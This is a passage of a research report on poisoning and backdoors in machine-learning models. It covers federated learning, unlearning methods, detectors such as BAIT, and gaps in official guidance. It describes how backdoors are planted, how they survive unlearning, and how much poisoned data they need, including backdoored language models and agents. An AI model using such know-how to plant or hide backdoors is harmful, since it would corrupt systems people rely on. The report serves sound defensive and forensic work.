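| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |

Three of the five methods made the poisoned model less accurate. Further training on clean images did best, but it typically failed against targeted attacks. The model's general accuracy could still be good when this happened, so a developer who checked only accuracy would think the repair had worked.

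Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect of poison is hard to remove. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move it in a different direction from ordinary examples. Suppose a model has two parameters and should be at (2, 0), but poison has pushed it to (2, 3). If the clean examples affect only the first parameter, training on them will never bring the second back to 0. The team confirmed both patterns in simple linear models, which is weaker evidence about deep networks.

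The largest language model in the study was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Unlearning methods failed there too, though not always the same ones as in the image classifier. Gradient ascent, for example, reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. The evidence for larger language models is indirect. Boisvert and colleagues found that their agents kept a backdoor through fine-tuning on clean examples, but they didn't use an unlearning method that was given the poisoned examples, which might do better.

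Other researchers have found backdoors easier to remove. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026), a backdoor soon disappeared from a model during further training without the poisoned data. How easily a backdoor can be removed probably depends heavily on the attack. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, also found that success varied with the type of poisoning and the setting. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that removed one backdoor will remove another.

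### When some of the poison is still unknown

Even full retraining works only if investigators have found enough of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when investigators know only part of it. In one experiment, 1% of the training data was bad. Retraining without 80% of the bad examples still failed to remove their effects, because the model learned the same behaviour from the rest.

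An investigator can miss some of the poisoned data and still stop the attack if what remains is less than the attack needs. For the customer-service agent in the study by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 poisoned traces nearly always worked and 80 hardly ever did, so finding and removing a fifth of them might have been enough. If the attacker had delivered 1,000 traces, removing a fifth would have left 800, far more than the attack needed.

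Unlearning can sometimes do better than retraining when only some of the poisoned data has been identified. Selective synaptic dampening weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poison than for other data. In tests by Goel and colleagues, it removed a simple BadNets backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified, probably because the remaining images relied on the same parameters. But it was among the eight methods that failed against subtler attacks in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. It also reduced accuracy by an average of 5.68% in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), which introduced an improved version that cut the loss to 1.41%.

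A company that bought a ready-made model may have none of the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead uses a small set of newly made examples with the suspected fault. It builds on task arithmetic, in which researchers train a copy of a model on some examples, treat the change in its parameters as the skill it learned, and add or subtract that change. Subtracting a backdoor this way nearly eliminated the attack and did little other damage. In the hospital case, investigators could create such examples by pasting bright rectangles onto scans and labeling them "healthy", but they would have to suspect the rectangle first.

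### Removing the wrong client

A repair based on a mistaken trace can harm people who had nothing to do with the attack. Suppose the network wrongly traces the attack to the children's hospital, which supplied 300 of its 9,000 scans, and the other hospitals have only 30 scans of children between them. Excluding the children's hospital removes 3% of all scans but 91% of the scans of children. If children make up 4% of the test scans and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points. The network might call the repair a success while the model misses pneumonia in far more children.

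These figures are invented, but FedGT did make a skin-image model less accurate by removing honest clients with unusual data. FLForensics also flags some honest clients, which tend to hold many examples of the attacker's label. Cao and colleagues found that FedRecover matched full retraining even when a detector wrongly excluded half of the honest clients. However, the retrained model also lacked those clients' data, so the comparison doesn't show how their absence affected the model. A network that doubts a trace could train one model with the suspected client and one without it, then compare the two for each group of patients.

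If investigators miss a malicious client, the backdoor may survive, and the network may trust the model more than before because it has supposedly been repaired. *BadFU* (2025) describes an attack in which removing data activates a backdoor. The attacker supplies poisoned examples along with others that mask their effect, then asks the network to unlearn the masking ones. In one MNIST test, this unlearning raised the attack success rate from 24% to 60%.

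### Testing a repair

If investigators have the exact trigger, they can test the repaired model by adding the trigger to new inputs. They should count correct answers as well as attack successes, because a model can stop giving the attacker's answer and still be wrong. In *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025), a repair reduced the attack success rate on MNIST from 100% to 10%, but the model correctly classified only 57% of digits with the trigger.

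Investigators often know of only a few inputs that the model got wrong. The radiologist noticed a small bright rectangle, but the trigger might be its brightness, its position or just one of its corners. Investigators can vary each feature separately on scans of patients known to be ill and compare the model's answers before and after the repair. The old model's answers show which variations set off the backdoor, and the repaired model should get those scans right. Testing it only on the original scans might miss a backdoor that still responds to a slightly larger rectangle.

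*Delta-Influence* (2024) lists several software methods for reconstructing a trigger from clean data and the model, typically by looking for a small change that makes the model give the same wrong label to many different inputs. Investigators can run such a search on the model before repair to learn more about the trigger, and again after repair to look for any remaining backdoor.

They also need enough test inputs. If the trigger still worked on 3% of scans, a test of 100 scans would find no failures about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 1,000 scans, that chance would be practically zero, but only for the variations tested.

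A developer can also test the unlearning method itself. One way, which *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) describes, is to plant a known backdoor and measure its success rate before and after unlearning. This can be too easy, because some backdoors fade with any further training. Pawelczyk and colleagues add faint random noise to some training examples instead and keep a record of it. For each marked example, they calculate

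score = (g · ξ) / (ε · |g|)

where ξ is the noise, ε is its strength and g shows how the model's loss changes when the input changes. If the model has forgotten the marked examples, the scores average about zero. Most of the eight methods did well on a standard test of whether a model remembers its training examples, but the noise revealed traces that this test had missed.

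## Which investigative tools exist today, and why are there so few?

A hospital network can read how FLForensics works, but it can't simply switch on a similar tool in its training software. The documentation of the main federated learning frameworks describes how to log who connected and save the shared model, but no function that traces a wrong answer to a client. For purchased data, an organisation can install programs that do parts of the investigation. The most thoroughly tested software looks for backdoors in finished models, but doesn't identify whose data put them there.

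### What federated learning frameworks record

Flower, an open-source framework, offers an audit log in its Enterprise version. According to Flower's *Configure Audit Logging*, each entry records the time, the user or client that acted, its IP address, the action and its outcome. Entries also have fields for the training run and a hash of the program, but both are empty in the sample entry for a client fetching a message. The log could show that hospital C connected at 10:27 on a certain day, but not what the hospital sent.

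Operators who want to keep more have to write the code themselves. The server example in Flower's *Save and load model checkpoints* stores only the shared model, at chosen intervals. An older Flower guide, *Save and Load Model Checkpoints*, extends the function that combines the clients' results to also save the combined weights. Each client's results pass through the same function, so an operator could save them there too. The Vector Institute's *fl4health.servers.base_server module* documents a similar server whose function for running a round already returns each client's parameters alongside the combined ones.

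NVIDIA's framework, NVFLARE, writes audit files on both the clients and the server. According to NVFLARE's *Auditing*, an entry can include the ID of the related event on the other machine, so an investigator can check a client's log against the server's. This is useful because the server may be the source of the attack. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that a compromised server can alter clients' weights or help a client plant a backdoor. But the audit format has no field for the updates themselves.

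In NVFLARE's source code, the component for edge devices, such as phones, adds each new update to a running total and increases a counter instead of keeping the updates separate. Developers have good reasons to hold as little as possible in memory. In a test with a 5-gigabyte model and four clients, a recent version reduced the server's peak memory use by 60% to 75%, according to NVFLARE's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2*. Storing every client's update in that test would take 20 gigabytes per round.

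FATE is a framework for organisations that train models together. Its scheduling software, FATE Flow, saves each finished model in a folder whose name lists the parties. According to *联合模型注册中心*, the page on its joint model registry, FATE Flow saves intermediate versions only if the operator asks for them, for example to resume an interrupted run. FATE Flow's feature list includes data-flow tracking and job monitoring, but nothing for tracing poison. Another framework, APPFL, can be configured to save the trained model at set intervals.

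The closest to a ready-made tracing tool is the Flower version of FedDebug, which Gill and colleagues published as research code. Its standard demonstration has ten clients and takes about a minute. Gill and colleagues warn that results can vary between runs because the tool generates random inputs. FedDefender, their tool for backdoors, also runs on Flower.

### Software for purchased data and models

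Model-file scanners, such as ModelScan, look for malicious code that runs when someone opens a model file. A backdoor learned from poisoned data changes only the model's parameter values, so these scanners wouldn't find it. They can also miss malicious code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which infected model files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them.

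The Centre also recommends automatically testing outside data for poisoning before it reaches internal systems, but its advice on data doesn't name a program that does this. Guardrail models, an obvious candidate, missed most of the poisoned agent traces in tests by Boisvert and colleagues.

Two open-source libraries contain more relevant methods. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, can retrain a model without each source's data in turn, much like the test of the fraud filter's suppliers, but the test measures the model's general performance, which a backdoor hardly affects. Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, includes TracInCP, the influence score that often misses poison unless someone corrects for the length of the gradients. Both libraries are for programmers who already have the training data.

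Provenance software could help preserve that data in a usable form. Safronov and colleagues argue that detecting poisoning requires dataset versions, reproducibility and a way to trace outputs back to inputs. They consider model cards (the descriptions developers publish with their models) unsuitable for forensic analysis. Their own system, TAIBOM, verifies only what happened to a dataset after someone signed it.

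### Searching finished models for backdoors

The largest effort to build detection tools was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations acquire models without seeing the training data. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that finding poisoned data was outside the initial scope, apart from limited exploration.

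NIST ran the programme's public contest. In each round, teams submitted programs to identify which models in a hidden collection contained backdoors. Two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, as in the tests of repaired models. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful.

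The table shows the best results for trigger inversion and closely related methods in nine rounds. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Round | What the models did | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify images | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classify images | 0.93 |
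| March 2021 | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answer questions about a text | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Find objects in images | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classify images | 0.86 |
| November 2023 | Detect malicious Android apps | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detect traffic that controls hacked computers | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generate text (large language models) | 1.00 |

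One of the two perfect scores for language models came from a program called BAIT. A backdoored model has learned the attacker's answer as a fixed sequence of words, so when given the first word, it tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the model's vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence. Across a wider set of language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task.

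BAIT recovers the answer that the attacker trained the model to give, and an investigator can then search the training data for that phrase. But the method depends on the answer being fixed, so it would probably find nothing in a model whose responses had become generally positive about Ronald Reagan.

The contest also used only language models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar test on question-answering models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05, so weak backdoors aren't always harder to detect. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. They list agents and language models with more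 than seven billion parameters among the areas that still need work.

False alarms were a persistent problem. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors. If the scanner catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. A flag is more likely to be correct after an incident, when the investigator has already seen the model fail in a suspicious way.

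Some apparent false alarms reveal real weaknesses, because clean models can learn shortcuts that work like triggers, such as associating cows with grass. In the hospital case, a detector might well find the bright rectangle, but that wouldn't show whether an attacker had added it or a portable scanner had stamped it on the images.

### From a backdoor to its source

Even when a detector correctly finds a backdoor, the backdoor may not have come from training data. An attacker can change a model's weights directly or build the backdoor into its architecture. Reese and colleagues describe an early attack that needed none of the original data because the attackers generated artificial examples from the finished model and trained it further on those. A company that treated a positive scan as proof against its data supplier could therefore accuse the wrong firm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun urge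 the same caution with backdoor checks as with influence scores.

To connect a backdoor with a supplier, an investigator has to find the trigger or the attacker's answer in that supplier's data, but a reconstructed trigger may be too distorted to recognise. One TrojAI team built a program called FEUD, which describes a reconstructed image trigger in words and then redraws it more realistically. In a competition, 100 people tried to identify such triggers from a list of eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For FEUD's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised elephant skin and 3% an apple.

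The table compares the software that comes closest to what an investigator needs.

| Tool | Task | Setting and data | Status | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flower audit log** | Records who connected and what they did | Federated, any data | Maintained product; Enterprise version only | Logs events but doesn't trace |
| **NVFLARE audit files** | Record events on server and clients | Federated, any data | Maintained product | Log events but don't trace |
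| **FATE Flow registry** | Saves finished models and, optionally, earlier versions | Federated, any data | Uncertain; a copy of the FATE Flow code page shows its latest change in July 2024 | Stores models but doesn't trace |
| **FedDebug for Flower** | Looks for a faulty client | Federated, images | Research code | Found every client with entirely wrong labels, but did badly when clients had different mixes of labels |
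| **Adversarial Robustness Toolbox** | Tests data sources by retraining | Data held centrally | Open-source library | Depend on the method chosen |
| **Captum** | Scores training examples by influence | Data held centrally | Open-source library | TracInCP often missed poison without a correction |
| **OLMoTrace** | Finds training text that matches an answer | Text, for the Allen Institute for AI's open models | Public tool | Fast, but a match doesn't prove cause |
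| **BAIT** | Looks for a backdoor and the attacker's answer | Finished language models; needs no training data | Research method | Perfect in the TrojAI contest |

### Why tracing tools are scarce

The best-supported explanation is that organisations must store evidence before they know whether they will need it. The storage costs are measurable, and stored updates put patients' privacy at risk. Research on tracing also seems to be more common where the evidence is available at no extra cost. *Beware What You Autocomplete* lists several studies of systems that look up documents before answering. In these systems, investigators can trace a wrong answer to a poisoned document among those the model has just retrieved. Code-completion models usually leave no retrieved documents or stored gradients, so the same methods don't work on them.

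The lack of a shared benchmark is also well documented, though its effect is harder to prove. Jia and colleagues counted how many clients FLForensics classified correctly, while ProToken was tested on whether its top-ranked client was one of the poisoned ones, so the figures can't show which tool is better. DATE-LM compares methods for ranking single examples, but not for identifying suppliers. TrojAI suggests that a common test can help. In three early image rounds, one team's detectors worked on a wider range of models each time. But the contest needed years of government funding, and its organisers had hoped more outside researchers would take part.

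The scarcity of disclosed poisoning incidents can't alone explain the shortage of tools. TrojAI's evaluators trained their own backdoored models to create test cases, and researchers could create others by simulating suppliers and hospitals. Real incidents would matter more for showing that a tool works outside the laboratory and for convincing anyone to buy it.

Vendors have motives for secrecy, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, but nobody has measured how much these motives affect the development of tools. The idea that vendors have slowed the development of tools by hiding their sources is therefore mostly conjecture. A vendor with good records might even want a tracing tool, to show customers that the poisoned data came from someone else.

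There is better evidence that researchers and developers concentrate on prevention. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* compares nine earlier surveys and finds plenty about attacks and defences but little about traceability or audit evidence. It adds that relevant techniques exist, but researchers rarely consider them together with other defences. Software shows the same preference. For example, Flower includes several robust aggregation rules, such as median and trimmed mean, which an operator can use without writing a new defence.

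This doesn't prove that the research system rewards prevention more, because low demand could also explain the lack of investigative tools. A defence is useful in every training round, but most operators may never need to trace an attack. Kuo and colleagues found that few organisations have adopted federated learning with other institutions, so the market for these tools may also be small.

### Is prevention a better use of money?

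The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives no figures for its view that prevention is often more effective, but there are good reasons for it. Checking data before training can prevent the harm to patients or customers that would lead to an investigation. It also catches ordinary mistakes, which may well be more common than attacks. A small company that buys one dataset a year would probably gain more from choosing its supplier carefully than from a forensic laboratory.

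But supporters of prevention acknowledge its limits. The Centre says poisoning can be hard to detect, especially if the data was already compromised at its source. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet public datasets and outside models. Some spending also serves both prevention and investigation. For example, a label showing which supplier provided each message helps a buyer compare suppliers before training and trace a failure afterwards.

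For the rest, the choice depends on how likely an incident is and how much the evidence would help. Suppose a network would pay $20,000 a year to store updates, and there is a 1% chance each year of an incident in which they would be useful. Storage pays for itself if it reduces the cost of such an incident by more than

$20,000 / 0.01 = $2,000,000

That is plausible for a model that diagnoses pneumonia, but much less so for one that recommends films. If the chance were 0.1%, the saving would have to be $20 million. Nobody has a reliable figure for this chance because few victims report what happened.

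A confidential register of incidents would help, especially if it recorded whether the victim had vetted the data and how long the repair took. Researchers could also run a contest in the style of TrojAI. Some teams would spend a fixed budget entirely on vetting, while others would spend part of it on records and tracing. An independent group would plant attacks and ordinary faults. The organisers could compare how many harmful answers each team's model gave before it was repaired, and how many innocent suppliers or hospitals each team accused.

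## What does official guidance say, and what does it leave out?

Government agencies and standards bodies offer plenty of advice on checking data before training, but much less on what to do after a model misbehaves. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre, NIST, the UK government and ETSI, a European standards body, have published guidance relevant to poisoned data. It gives buyers useful instructions, but the passages on poisoning contain no procedure for tracing a wrong answer to a supplier and give operators of federated learning little help with malicious clients.

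### Signed records and checks on arrival

The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They had in mind organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of power or water systems. Their advice to a company buying messages for a fraud filter comes down to five steps:

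1. Record where the data came from and what happens to it, in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. Check the dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, then sign it.
3. Have whoever changes the data sign the new version, and store every lasting change as a separate entry.
4. Consider requiring a formal certificate from the vendor that the data is free from known compromised material.
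5. Verify the database before each training run. If the check fails, stop and search the whole database for changes.

The agencies say that the log in the first step helps to identify the sources of maliciously modified data. The third step is just as useful to an investigator, who can spot an unsigned change to 300 labels if every legitimate change is signed, or trace a signed change to a person.

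Following other instructions in the same guidance destroys evidence. The agencies say that suspicious data "should not be stored" and that anyone who downloads a file should discard it if its hash doesn't match. Suppose the company catches and deletes 50 of the 350 poisoned messages in supplier Z's delivery. The remaining 300 still create the backdoor. When an analyst notices the problem months later, the 50 messages that could have revealed the phrase and pointed to Z no longer exist. Companies can have good reasons to delete such material, which may be illegal or contain malware, but the agencies don't ask the buyer to record what it rejected and who supplied it.

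The certificate in the fourth step covers only *known* compromised data, so a vendor that has never looked for poison can truthfully say that it knows of none. The NSA and its partners ask more of those who compile web-scale datasets. When they publish a dataset, they should certify, as far as they can, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material.

### Advice on poisoned data

Guidance from the NSA and its partners has a separate section on maliciously modified data. It recommends using software to look for unusual examples, cleaning the data before every training run, protecting the training pipeline, and keeping the metadata complete. It also suggests combining several models, so that if only some are poisoned, the others outvote them. An organisation would do all of this before or during training.

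The agencies suggest adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them, provided there are only a few. But in later experiments by Souly and colleagues, adding clean data did little to prevent a backdoor. The advice may work better against general biases like those Draganov and colleagues studied.

The agencies also offer a rule of thumb for telling an attack from data drift, the gradual change in a model's inputs after training. Drift is more likely if performance changes slowly, and an attack is more likely if it changes abruptly. A backdoor needn't change ordinary performance at all, so this rule would not flag the fraud filter. An abrupt change can also have an innocent cause. One of the agencies' own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen all at once.

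The guidance contains little about what to do after an attack. It lists incident response planning in a table of the stages of an AI system's life but doesn't describe what a plan for poisoned data should contain. The closest thing to a repair is a suggestion for handling statistical bias by collecting examples of biased answers and using further training to "undo" some of the bias.

### Federated learning as a privacy technique

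The NSA and its partners list federated learning as a way to protect privacy, alongside data masking and differential privacy. They recommend secure multi-party computation for training and using the model, and warn that such techniques can take a lot of computing power. They don't mention that a client might be malicious.

The most obvious way of following this advice removes the evidence that tools such as FLForensics need, because the server can access only the sum of the updates. This loss is avoidable, since the same kind of computation can also check individual updates, as SLVR does. But someone has to request those checks before training, and nothing in the guidance would prompt a hospital network to do so. A network that followed all of the guidance could therefore have good signed records of every hospital's scans but no record of the model updates each hospital sent.

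The UK government and NIST go into more detail in a joint series of ten posts, dated December 2023 to January 2025 (NIST, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Blog Series*, 2023). In one post, *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Joseph Near and David Darais explain three ways to hide updates from the server: secure aggregation, protected hardware and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. They treat the server as the threat and don't discuss poisoning.

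With homomorphic encryption, the server adds up encrypted updates, and a separate key holder decrypts only the total. Near and Darais say that the key holder must refuse to decrypt individual updates. They don't mention that, if the server kept the encrypted updates, investigators could use them as sealed evidence, with the key held by one organisation or split among the participants.

*Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), a later post by the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and its NIST partners, acknowledges that privacy protections can make harmful contributions difficult to detect. It adds that a malicious participant is often indistinguishable from an honest one with poor data. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool, interviewed for the post, point out that the server also has no benchmark for judging whether a participant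 is trustworthy. Clients' data differs, and nobody knows what the combined data should look like.

Huang and Dong were among the winners of a UK–US privacy technology competition that largely avoided these difficulties. The organisers distributed clean, consistent data evenly among the participants, included no poisoned data, and didn't require solutions to withstand participants who break the rules in arbitrary ways. The competition showed that teams could protect privacy under favourable conditions, but it provides little evidence about how to handle a clinic that screens mostly healthy people or an attacker who resembles such a clinic.

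The post names FLTrust and EIFFeL as defences that could help. It also says that practical software did not yet include much of this research, but probably would within a few years. Defences of this kind may still not be enough. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, FLTrust failed against two of the three attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Quarantine, audits and supplier reports

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and expanded it in March 2026 with partner agencies, including the NSA. The Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists quarantining and testing outside data among the main additions. The Centre doesn't discuss federated learning.

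Under the quarantine advice, a buyer puts a new dataset on an isolated system and runs automated tests for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. Only data that passes moves to internal systems. Quarantine is better for an investigator than deleting suspicious data at once, because the buyer has an untouched copy of the delivery for a while. But the Centre doesn't say how long to keep that copy, and a buyer could wipe the isolated system as soon as the data has passed.

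The Centre also pays more attention to what happens after something goes wrong. It wants organisations to:

- require and maintain an AIBOM, or equivalent documents;
- identify their suppliers' subcontractors as well as the suppliers;
- keep an incident response plan for the AI supply chain;
- make sure suppliers report incidents and respond to them as soon as they discover them;
- put security duties into contracts, which could include a right to audit the supplier.

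These would have helped with the fraud filter, where suppliers Y and Z had both bought messages from one subcontractor. But the Centre gives no model clauses, and it doesn't say which records a supplier should hand over after an incident or how long to keep them. A right to audit Z doesn't automatically give the buyer access to the files of Z's labelling firm, and a supplier can't report poisoned data it hasn't discovered.

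One of the Centre's suggestions for reducing risk resembles a tracing method, the leave-one-source-out test. An organisation can train several models on different datasets or subsets and compare their outputs, because a compromised dataset may make some of the models behave differently. The comparison would expose Z only if it included messages with the harmless-looking phrase. The Centre adds that this approach takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low.

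To reduce the risk from ready-made models, the guidance suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning them before use. This can disrupt malware hidden in a model's parameters, but it often reduces performance somewhat. It is less dependable against backdoors, which survived fine-tuning in the ready-made models that Boisvert and colleagues tested.

The Centre acknowledges that checksums, hashes and signatures cannot detect changes made before publication. It also says that a growing range of security tools is available "though their effectiveness can be hard to verify", so users should assess the tools themselves. But a small company has no collection of poisoned models to test a scanner on.

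### What NIST offers an investigator

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines, catalogues attacks and defences. Its passage on poison forensics cites the tool by Shan and colleagues, but is only a few sentences long and doesn't list the records an organisation would need for an investigation. NIST also says it deliberately leaves aside how organisations should make decisions about AI systems in light of these attacks.

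NIST is more sceptical of defences for federated learning than the NSA's advice might suggest. It warns that determined attackers can get past the aggregation rules meant to exclude malicious updates. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise help to some extent, but usually reduce accuracy. NIST also reports that most backdoors planted through malicious updates disappear over time if the compromised clients don't take part regularly. However, attackers can make a backdoor last longer by placing it in the parameters the model uses least. An investigator who finds a backdoor long after training might therefore look first at clients that took part regularly, without ruling out those that took part only briefly.

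NIST also says that research results routinely can't be compared because there are no reliable benchmarks. Without such benchmarks, a government endorsement of any one tracing tool would be premature.

### Recording where data came from

The clearest instruction for investigators is in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, a European standard that ETSI adopted in December 2025. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

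ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it, because it assumes they will probably discover poisoning after training, if at all. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, so that developers can check whether a reported attack affected their data.

Suppose somebody reports that an attacker took over a website on 1 May. A developer who collected its pages on 20 April can probably rule them out as a source of poison, but one who collected them on 10 May has reason to investigate them. If the second developer recorded only each page's address and collection date, without keeping a copy, they can't tell whether the page contained poison that day.

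For bought data, the same minimum might be a vendor's name and a delivery date, which would identify Z but not the labelling firm. ETSI does require an audit trail for datasets, models and prompts to support incident response, and it recommends that developers document the sources of fine-tuning data.

ETSI also requires organisations to write, test and maintain incident management and recovery plans, and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state". An earlier companion guide from ETSI illustrates such a plan with a fraud detection model. When fraud signals jump by 20%, the team investigates. It isolates recent training datasets, finds anomalies such as skewed entries, and goes back to an earlier version of the model.

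This is the most concrete account of an investigation in any of these documents, but it works better for an obvious failure than a hidden one. The backdoor in the fraud filter makes fraudulent messages look genuine, so it would not cause a jump in fraud signals. If the poisoned data arrived two years ago, isolating recent datasets would miss it, and the earlier version of the model might have the same backdoor.

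The ETSI standard also requires organisations to securely delete the applicable data when they retire a model. If investigators later find a backdoor in a newer model built from the old one, the data they need may be gone. ETSI recommends documenting a retention time but doesn't set a minimum.

ETSI's standard doesn't mention federated learning either. A hospital that keeps its own scans seems to fit the standard's definition of a "data custodian", an organisation that controls access to data and the data's integrity. But the duty to document training data falls mainly on the developer, who can't see the scans in federated learning. ETSI also notes that developers and operators may have legal roles under the EU's AI Act, as "providers" or "deployers", so meeting the standard doesn't mean they comply with the law.

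### What each document covers

In the table, "detailed" means the document gives steps an organisation could follow. "Mentioned" means it names the need or a possible remedy but leaves out most of the steps. The ratings for NIST cover its sections on poisoning and supply chains, and those for the UK–NIST series cover the two posts on model updates and data pipelines.

| Need | NSA and partners, 2025 | Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026 | NIST taxonomy, 2025 | UK–NIST posts, 2024 | ETSI standard, 2025 |
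|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intake checks** | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| **Retention of evidence** | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Detailed |
| **Tracing** | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| **Client accountability** | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| **Vendor duties after an incident** | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
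| **Repair** | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |

Some of these ratings are generous. ETSI is rated "mentioned" for vendor duties because it recommends that developers and operators support users during and after an incident, on terms agreed in contracts. That would cover the company that sold a poisoned model, but not clearly the one that sold the data. ETSI's "detailed" rating for evidence applies only to records about data, since it doesn't cover client updates.

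The agencies could fairly defend their short passages on tracing by saying that they wrote for a broad audience and that most organisations will never trace a poisoned example. That defence is less convincing for preserving evidence, because an expert hired later can't examine data the organisation didn't keep.

### Advice that depends on missing tools

An organisation can already follow much of this guidance using ordinary software or a contract. It can record a source and a date, hash and isolate a delivery, ask a vendor to name its subcontractors, and keep earlier models. Other advice assumes tools that don't exist or that nobody has shown to work reliably.

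| Advice | Source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that a web-scale dataset contains no malicious material | NSA and partners | A test that reliably recognises poison |
| Scan outside data automatically for poisoning | Australian Cyber Security Centre | A scanner that works on subtle attacks; most guardrail models missed the poisoned agent traces |
| Rebuild a model from its components and compare checksums | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Training that gives exactly the same parameters every time |
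| Check the quality of clients' data without seeing it | UK–NIST posts | A rule that separates attackers from honest clients with unusual data |

The first of these shows how much the size of a dataset matters. Suppose a buyer reads a random sample of Z's 40,000 messages, 300 of which are poisoned. That is 0.75% of the total, so the chance that a sample of 400 contains no poisoned message is

0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

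One person could read 400 messages in a day or two, though that person would still have to notice that a label was wrong.

In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, poison made up only 0.00016% of the text. If all documents were about the same length, a reader would need a random sample of about

3 / 0.0000016 ≈ 1.9 million documents

for the same 95% chance of meeting even one poisoned document. At a minute each, that is more than 15 years of full-time work. A reader who found nothing still couldn't certify that the other documents were clean.

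Software can search data faster than people can, but it must be told what to look for. NIST cites research showing that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. A program can search for known triggers or odd text, but no program can rule out every backdoor by examining the data alone. An investigator has an advantage because the model's wrong answer provides some of the missing assumptions about the attack.

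The NSA and its partners say that organisations must ultimately ensure that their data contains no malicious material, but they seem to recognise how difficult this is. They call filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods at present. For web crawls, they suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, as when an image has the same caption everywhere. This would stop an attacker who controls a few pages, but it might not stop the automated comment posting that Graf and colleagues consider feasible, because spam also appears on many sites.

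The agencies say organisations that lack the resources for the necessary checks shouldn't use web-crawled datasets until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Anyone can follow that advice, but it would rule out most open training datasets for language models.

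## What should an organisation do before and after an incident?

Most of what an investigator can find out depends on decisions the organisation made before training. Each measure below has one of three labels. "Tested" means experiments support it, usually on small models with poison the researchers planted themselves. "Official" means a government or standards body recommends it or includes it in a template contract, which doesn't prove it works. "Inferred" means it follows from the evidence on tracing and repair but has neither kind of support.

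### Contract terms for purchased data

Before signing a contract, a buyer should find out who owns the vendor, who might influence it and how it protects its data. The Atlantic Council's think-tank report *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends these "know your supplier" checks, modelled partly on banks' checks on their customers. It also points out that encryption and access controls are the wrong remedy for poisoning. A vendor with excellent security can still sell poisoned data, so the buyer also needs contract terms that help after a failure.

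Governments have published contract terms that a buyer can adapt, though these were written for AI systems, not datasets. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a non-binding working document for public bodies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is for Australian government buyers, who can leave out many of its clauses.

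| Term | What the published clauses offer | What a data buyer should add | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
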